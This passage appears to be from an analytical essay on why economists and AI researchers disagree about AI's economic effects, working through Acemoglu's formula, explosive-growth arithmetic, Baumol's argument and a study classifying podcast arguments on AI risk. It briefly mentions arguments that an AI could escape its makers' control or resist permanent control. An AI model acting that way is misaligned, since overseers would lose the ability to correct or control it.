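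The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. One participant might picture AI that barely passes the threshold in 2030, and another might picture a superintelligence. Both would be forecasting growth under rapid progress, so the difference between their forecasts would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics. This problem affects the 2050 forecasts more, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030 and participants have to imagine the next twenty years themselves. Karger and colleagues accept the general point but doubt that it changed the results much, since participants who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

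Cunningham may still be right about the published forecasts, which assume very different kinds of AI. Two calculations show how far apart those assumptions are.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, is the best-known source of a low estimate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average cost saving. The 2024 working paper uses four inputs:

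- AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6%.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each task.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks.

Multiplying them gives 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7%. This is the total gain over ten years, so productivity would grow about 0.07 percentage points faster each year. Acemoglu lowers the estimate to 0.55% because he expects later tasks to be harder for AI than those in early experiments. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, calls an extra 0.71 percentage points plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's annual gain.

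Acemoglu is more pessimistic than most economists. Those in the survey expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, compared with 0.97% in the latest data. That increase is three times as large as the one he expects from AI, though they may have had other causes in mind too. Other economists who count tasks in a similar way estimate up to 1.3 points a year, nearly twenty times his figure. They differ from him on parameters, assuming that AI can profitably do more tasks and that companies adopt it faster.

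The table below raises Acemoglu's inputs in steps. One column applies his formula, which multiplies the inputs. The other two show the exact gain under opposite assumptions about spending. In one, people keep buying the same mix of things however cheap some of them become. In the other, they buy enough more of whatever gets cheaper to keep each task's share of spending the same. Labour's share is 57% throughout.

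| Inputs | Tasks affected | Labour cost saved | Acemoglu's formula | Same mix of purchases | Same shares of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Companies use AI for every task it could affect | 19.9% | 27% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| AI also saves much more labour | 19.9% | 64% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12% |
| AI does half of all tasks very cheaply | 50% | 90% | 26% | 34% | 93% |
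| AI does every task almost free | 100% | 99% | 56% | 130% | 1,280% |

In the first two rows, the three methods nearly agree. Someone who thinks Acemoglu's estimate is too low can keep his formula, use larger inputs and get a gain several times as big. In the third row, the gain depends on what people do with the savings, which the formula ignores because it assumes small changes. In the last row, the formula fails completely. It can never give a gain above 57%, or about 4.6% a year for a decade, even if AI does all human work for free.

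*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) mistakenly goes past this limit. Its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task takes by 8%. From this it projects a 175.1% rise in workers' productivity, puts that figure into Acemoglu's formula in place of the cost saving, and leaves out the 23% step. The result is about 20% over ten years. But a worker who gets 2.75 times as much done costs 64% less per task, not 175% less, since nobody can save more than the whole cost. The third row of the table uses the correct figure and gives between 7% and 12%. The mistake would be harmless for a small change, because a worker who gets 10% more done costs 9% less per task.

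The formula also leaves out the value of anything new, and changing one of its four inputs would not fix that. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula is presented as covering all of AI's effects on the economy but excludes the most important ones, above all research. The post argues that even a modest shift towards computing-intensive research could double productivity growth. The formula counts the saving if AI makes it cheaper to write up the results of a drug trial, but it counts nothing if AI discovers a drug for a disease that had no treatment, because there was no existing cost to reduce.

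### When an economy can build its own workers

Growth models in which AI replaces nearly all labour start instead from how an economy uses its savings. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with buildings and equipment worth 300. It invests 21, of which 15 replaces what wears out, so its capital grows by 6, or 2%. The number of workers stays the same, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If capital earns 43% of income, 2% more capital raises output by only about 0.9%.

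If machines can do all the work, an economy with 2% more machines also has 2% more workers, and output rises by 2%. So replacing labour removes the diminishing returns, but it doesn't cause explosive growth by itself, because growth also depends on how much each machine produces. Suppose AI workers are so productive that equipment worth 100 produces output worth 100 a year. If the economy invests 35 of that and loses 5 to wear, capital and output both grow by 30% a year, and after ten years output is nearly fourteen times as large.

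| | Acemoglu's calculation | An economy that builds its workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI does | 4.6% | 100% |
| Does new investment add workers? | No | Yes |
| Gain after ten years | 0.7% | About 1,280% |

Research would strengthen the effect. If AI workers also produce ideas that make each machine more productive, the growth rate itself rises over time. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), review the arguments for and against such growth. They give it roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, and cite regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of aligning AI as reasons for wide uncertainty.

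The two calculations hardly conflict, since one assumes AI that does a twentieth of the work and the other assumes AI that does all of it. Cunningham is right to that extent. But in the second calculation, unlike in Acemoglu's, output is also invested in building more workers. An economist could accept that AI will do every task and still deny that an economy could build AI workers this fast, because energy, chips or land would run short. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey cited power plants, data centres and chips as such limits. Investors could also refuse to put 35% of output into machines, although some countries have invested at that rate for years.

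### The last task

The economists' main structural argument holds even if AI is powerful. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far fewer workers to make the same goods. Because musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The parts of an economy that resist automation therefore take up a growing share of its costs, and they come to determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

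Suppose buyers spend 80 of every 100 dollars on work that AI can do and 20 on work that only people can do, and want the two in fixed proportions.

| How much cheaper AI makes its part | Total cost of the old 100 | Share that goes on human work | How much more the economy can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 20% | Same |
| 10 times | 28 | 71% | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 96% | 4.8 times |
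| Free | 20 | 100% | 5 times |

Making AI a hundred times cheaper instead of ten times cheaper raises output by only about a third. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, with costs in place of research time. On this argument, the economy can't grow past five times its old size until people get better at their 20% of the work.

Defenders of explosive growth reply that there need not be any tasks left that only humans can do. If human work shrinks from 20% of costs to 2%, the economy can grow fifty-fold before it reaches the limit, and if AI does everything, there is no limit of this kind. Anyone who expects strong AGI soon will therefore expect few or no such tasks to remain.

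The second part of the reply is that even if some tasks do remain, they limit how large the economy can get, not how fast it gets there. An economy that grows five-fold in ten years has grown by about 17% a year, which is far outside historical experience, even if growth then stops. The same five-fold growth spread over forty years would be about 4% a year, close to what the surveyed experts expect if AI progress is rapid. Economists who think growth will stay near 4% therefore have to argue that adoption will be slow, in addition to making Baumol's argument.

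Baumol's defenders can point to work that people want a human to do. A robot might play the quartet perfectly and still sell few tickets. No improvement in AI will remove such tasks, because the person doing them is part of what customers pay for. Nobody knows how much people would spend on this work in an economy where everything else is nearly free. If they spent most of their income on it, measured growth would slow even as machines produced more and more, because statisticians weight each product by its share of spending. The disagreement would then be partly about whether GDP growth is a good measure of transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, mentions that some participants with the highest growth forecasts doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant indicator.

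Whether human tasks will remain is a factual question, and economists can estimate how easily customers would accept a machine's version. But neither side can measure this yet for machines that do not exist, and current data only describe customers choosing between people and today's AI.

### Training, selection and exposure

The two professions might also differ for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Economists learn to start from long historical records. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Computer scientists are more used to quantities that double every year or two. The historical record may be a poor guide because no economy has had machines that could replace most workers.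 But a computer scientist who has never studied why factories took forty years to reorganise around electric motors may underestimate how long new technology takes to raise productivity.

The superforecasters offer a partial check, because their record comes from predicting many kinds of events rather than from either profession. In the February 2026 sample, they expected 3.4% growth in 2050 if progress is rapid, below the economists' 4.0%. In the earlier sample, they expected 4.0%, above the economists' 3.5%. So people without an economist's training can be as cautious as economists, though superforecasters also learn to start from historical averages.

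Selection probably matters more. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy is more likely to join an AI company, and once there has a financial reason to keep expecting it. Karger and colleagues also got only 27 usable replies from about 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, counted before removing duplicates. People with the most extreme views, and those busiest building AI, may have been the least willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire for $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Reweighting by experience and region hardly changed the results, but only two of the 69 economists came from the well-known group.

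Participants may also have relied too much on the historical data displayed prominently beside each question, as Karger and colleagues suggest. This could explain why forecasts are so close together overall, but not why economists and AI researchers diverge when they imagine rapid progress, since both groups saw the same data.

Exposure to current systems is harder to assess, because the survey did not record how much each person used AI. If working with the best models made people expect faster progress, the computer scientists should have given the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists did, but they gave it a lower one. The staff of AI companies may know about unreleased models, and the AI professionals gave the highest figure, but by only three points.

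Two surveys give some evidence of how economists respond to news about AI. The median economist in the first sample gave rapid progress a 10% chance. In the panel's February 2026 survey, which used different economists and mostly took place later, the median was 20%. The median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% both times, while the forecast for 2050 rose from 2.5% to 3.0%. Part of the change may come from the different sample. But if economists had doubled the probability of rapid progress because of what they had seen, and left their 2030 growth forecasts alone, that would be the pattern expected from a structural difference.

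Job-market evidence has not settled the matter either. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers, and their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but the fall was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Someone who expects rapid change can see the American figures as its beginning, while an economist can reasonably suspect another cause.

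### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand

Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but they argue much as economists do. The economists in the survey most often explained their forecasts by slow diffusion and the history of general-purpose technologies. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restate a similar thesis, that a long causal chain separates AI's capabilities from its effects on society. Someone's profession is therefore a poor guide to which account they hold.

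In his World Bank slides, Narayanan makes a calculation like Acemoglu's. He starts from the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, 0.5% to 3.5%, and calculates that labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saves a quarter of the time it is used for. He also expects AI to follow the same path as the internet, which became part of most knowledge work over a few decades, ruined some professions and had only a small effect on productivity.

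But he also questions the task model he takes from economists, in which a job is a bundle of tasks, machines automate tasks one by one, and new tasks appear for people. He notes that radiology has kept growing despite Hinton's forecast and adds, "Maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks." If he is right, multiplying a share of tasks by a saving per task is the wrong way to predict what happens to a profession, whether the predicted effect is small or large. The economists' own forecasts fit his doubt to some extent. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between whether economists expected an occupation to grow and how exposed its tasks are to AI, by a standard measure.

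Under the heading "Who are the right experts?", Narayanan argues that people who work in a field know much more than AI experts in computer science or economics about what AI can and cannot do for their work. On this view, a radiologist is better placed than either kind of expert to forecast how AI will affect radiology. This is a claim about what should count as evidence, and it sets him apart from both groups in the survey. One weakness of the claim is that a radiologist knows how AI performs in hospitals today, but has no special knowledge of what AI companies will release in 2030 or how a whole economy would respond.

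Narayanan and Kapoor seem more sceptical than economists about how capable AI will become, but they concede more about what would follow if it did, and the survey treats these as separate questions. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years, while the average economist gives a 14% chance to the survey's rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. But Narayanan and Kapoor also signed the statement that things would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. The rapid scenario falls a little short of strong AGI, which would cover virtually all tasks. Even so, the median economist's forecast for 2050 under that scenario, 3.5% growth and 6% unemployment, is a more normal future than Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from strong AGI.

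## Classifying the arguments by what they disagree about

Truong and colleagues analyzed spoken arguments to find where two groups' reasoning diverges. Surveys can measure how far apart the groups' conclusions are, but they rarely show this. The arguments came from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of two- to three-hour interviews with scientists, executives and critics. The study appeared in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision covers 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

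### Five kinds of premise

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarised what a guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then rebuilt the reasoning as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and settled on a final one. The models also added premises that the speaker had left unsaid but the argument needed. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and fully accepted 196, but they did not check the later steps.

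On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and excluded pairs that came from a single person, leaving 9,182. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as conclusions that one person could not hold at once.

The models then searched those pairs for the premises that clashed, which Truong and colleagues call divergences. A divergence is derivative if settling another divergence would make it disappear, and otherwise it is a root. Suppose Ada and Tom disagree about whether the insurers will wait for a new flood map and about whether building can start this year. If they agreed about the insurers, they would also agree about the start date, so their disagreement about the insurers is the root.

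The table lists the five types of premise, an example of each from a guest, and how often each occurred in the debate about existential risk.

| Type | What the speaker claims | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was so | Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
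| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Definitional | A term means or includes something | Controlling superintelligence for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or required | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |

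Speakers made factual claims more often than any other kind but seldom clashed over them. They made few forecasts, yet a quarter of the roots were clashes between forecasts. Causal claims produced the most roots, and their share of the roots was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the premises. Because the thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, Truong and colleagues also resampled the conclusions, which put that gap between 6.4 and 16.9 points. They describe the causal dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists think people can anticipate and control what they design, while pessimists expect abilities and failures that nobody foresaw.

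### A gradual rise and a perpetual machine

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on the podcast that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them step by step. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven divergences between them and marked three as roots:

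- **Forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive through a series of slightly smarter systems. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malevolent people.
- **Causal:** LeCun thinks that because many groups will build AI, good systems can defeat rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure leaves no second chance.
- **Factual:** LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy says that in cybersecurity people can recover from their mistakes, and that here they could not.

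The other four derive from the forecast. LeCun, for example, compares AI with the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of fine-tuning without first discovering a general principle of safety. On this reading, whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison depends on whether AI improves slowly enough for people to fine-tune it. Truong and colleagues point out that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they think the dispute comes down to three researchable questions.

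However, it is doubtful that the forecast is the root of the disagreement. One person could believe both that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that AI systems will go on improving until they modify themselves, so the two statements seem to fail the study's own test for a conflict. Even the conclusions may be compatible. Yampolskiy is writing about the long run and software that stays free of errors for a hundred years or more, while LeCun gives no period. Someone could expect people to manage AI well for decades and still agree that no guarantee lasts forever. Similarly, *AI 2027* and the normal-technology account look more opposed than they are because their claims cover different years.

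### Disagreements that escape the count

Truong and colleagues count a divergence only where two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition. They exclude differences of emphasis and arguments about different parts of a problem. This makes the count clearer, but it leaves out differences that are common when people talk past each other. For example, the economist Paul Krugman said that automation today is not a different kind of threat from earlier shifts. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, said that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible but found no clashing premises, because Krugman was discussing how fast machines are eliminating jobs and Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention. The pair therefore adds nothing to the percentages.

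The rule probably hides less in the debate about existential risk than elsewhere, because only 18% of the pairs in that debate did not conflict. In a separate debate about whether AI companions help or harm human relationships, 74% did not conflict, which Truong and colleagues take as a sign that the two sides were not discussing a shared proposition. About 10% of the roots in the companion debate were definitional, so the models can find disputes about meaning when speakers make them explicit. In the existential-risk debate, the models recorded a dispute about whether the superintelligence scenario is coherent, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. The models are more likely to miss it when two speakers use a word in different senses without noticing. They could easily classify Ada and Tom's two senses of "rebuilt" as a disagreement about forecasts.

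Disputes about evidence are harder still to find in the results. The investor Marc Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypothesis and are therefore speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of AI catastrophe, described step by step how an AI could escape its makers' control. Truong and colleagues comment that this is partly a dispute about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". They acknowledge that none of their five types covers such a dispute. The models labelled one of this dispute's two roots factual and the other causal. In a few other pairs, Truong and colleagues themselves filed disagreements about evidence under "evaluative". Disagreeing about what counts as evidence is one sign of a difference in worldview, so the percentages may spread part of any worldview difference across the other types.

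They give two reasons to trust their finding that values matter little. The models supplied unstated values wherever an argument needed them, and the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts. Both are reasonable points about moral values, but neither helps with disagreements about evidence.

The podcast's guests also differ in whether AI alarms them, which is a separate question from how quickly it will change the world. Several of the optimists expect superintelligence and think it will rescue humanity from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. The question closest to the dispute between the two accounts is how quickly decisive capability can emerge. The models collected 21 optimistic arguments and 35 pessimistic ones on that question. Ten of the optimistic arguments are that nobody can see a near-term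 path to superintelligence, and only one is that improving one part of a complex system exposes a bottleneck elsewhere. None of the 38 optimistic mechanisms in the catalogue is the slow reorganisation of firms, hospitals and courts, on which the normal-technology account depends, though one speaker makes a version of that argument in the debate about jobs.

Calling a difference "causal" also doesn't show whether it is one of parameters or structure. People can disagree about how fast the crews work, or about whether crews matter before the insurers pay. Both disputes are causal, but only the second needs a new model. Causal claims are also hard to separate from forecasts. The 2025 version of the study traced the debate about jobs mainly to causal premises, but in the revision 48% of that debate's roots are forecasts and 38% are causal.

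### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini, drawing on the history of ideas about technology, reach nearly the opposite verdict. They distinguish transformationalists, who believe that AGI is near and will change society profoundly, from sceptics, who doubt that AI will live up to such expectations. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak sceptics will forecast the distant future of technology but expect slower progress. Strong sceptics think such forecasts are meaningless, or at least less worthwhile than forecasts about the next few years.

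Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, before either account appeared. In their terms, the fast-takeover account would be weakly transformationalist, since it gives medians and leaves some chance that superintelligence never comes. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, which is more than many sceptics would grant. They forecast fifty years in which people do many jobs better than AI, as a weak sceptic might. But they also decline to look beyond the world they describe, as a strong sceptic would.

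According to Fisher and Severini, anyone with a view on AI's long-term effects has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people tell if they had built it?
- What span of time is appropriate for predictions about technology?
- Will technological development accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

They argue that no answer to these questions can be proven scientifically, and conclude that the camps disagree more about philosophy, specifically how technology and history work, than about the machines.

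The question about acceleration seems less philosophical than they suggest. They recast it as a race between bottlenecks and innovations, in which technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster and takes off if innovations do. Parts of that race are measurable. Citing the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Fisher and Severini report that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress steady. An AI company that multiplied its research labour a hundredfold would far exceed that growth if research needed only labour. Whether labour is enough depends partly on how well it can replace experiments. Economists can estimate such quantities from past data, but they cannot yet observe how quickly bottlenecks appear when AI does the research.

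One disagreement that Fisher and Severini describe shows how data can fail to settle a question of this kind. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis agree that an individual technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil thinks each new technology rises more steeply than the last, so that overall progress is exponential. Modis thinks overall progress may also follow an S-curve, with the present near its middle. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the levelling off will come, which would make it a parameter difference. An exponential and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve starts to level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

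Like Kurzweil, Narayanan uses the image of stacked S-curves, but he draws a different lesson from it. In Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), where he and Kokotajlo set out their views, Narayanan said that people on the steep part of any one curve always feel they are living at a special moment.

### Sorting claims from the two accounts

Applying both classifications to three central claims gives the following result.

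| Claim | Other side's answer | Type of premise in dispute | Fisher and Severini's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once AI automates AI research, superintelligence follows within a year or two (fast-takeover) | Obstacles outside the company would still limit it | Causal | Whether development accelerates |
| AI's effects will take decades, as electricity's did (normal-technology) | AI companies and governments will not wait for everyone else | Causal, with agreed facts about electricity | Whether development accelerates, and what span of history to use |
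| AI will become superintelligent (fast-takeover) | On some definitions the word describes nothing definite | Definitional | Whether people could recognise non-biological intelligence |

The classifications agree most on the claim about automated research. Kokotajlo gave Undark an early version of the *AI 2027* story, in which research inside one company runs at least ten times as fast and superintelligence probably arrives less than a year after the coding milestone. Even if Narayanan conceded the tenfold speed-up, he would still deny that it leads to superintelligence, because he thinks many abilities require feedback from the outside world. The root disagreement is therefore about whether faster research leads to superintelligence, which makes the difference structural.

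Real events sometimes let us apply the root test. In the same episode, Narayanan said that language models were "categorically incapable" of adapting to changed rules in chess as people can. Although the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are not chess, the rise in scores on them during 2026 makes "categorically" hard to defend. Narayanan has not changed his main conclusion, so his disagreement with Kokotajlo probably did not depend on that premise.

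Both sides accept the history of electricity but disagree about whether it applies to AI, much as LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about past countermeasures. The premise scheme classifies this as a causal question about whether AI spreads through the same slow institutions. Fisher and Severini's scheme also identifies a disagreement about which evidence to use. Narayanan and Kapoor extrapolate from more than a century of general-purpose technologies, and Narayanan adds seventy years of mistaken forecasts that AGI was near. The fast-takeover authors extrapolate from a few years of rapid growth in what AI can do. More data on AI's spread will gradually show whether electricity was a good guide, but anyone deciding now must choose which record to trust.

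Under both classifications, better estimates alone cannot settle the dispute over superintelligence, but the dispute shrinks once the two sides accept a list of tasks. Only half of Fisher and Severini's question about intelligence divides the two accounts, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would know AGI when they had it but do not claim that intelligence has to be biological.

The schemes differ in how they treat Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045. A count of clashing premises would miss the refusal, because someone who declines to make a forecast has asserted nothing that could clash with another person's forecast. Under Fisher and Severini's scheme, the refusal is a plain answer to the question about time spans. The researchers also differ on what people can do about a disagreement. Truong and colleagues think research and critical tests can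 narrow causal disputes, while Fisher and Severini suspect that some of their questions may never be fully answerable. A company that automated its research would strongly test the first claim in the table, though perhaps too late to help anyone decide how to prepare for such automation.

Fisher and Severini set aside whether AGI would help or harm people, so their questions do not cover the dispute about control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts that fits this dispute better. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and the grouping correlated strongly with when they would prefer AGI to arrive. Those who had never heard of terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, worried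 less and were more likely to see AI as a tool. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Unfamiliarity cannot explain Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they have publicly debated the safety arguments with the people who make them.
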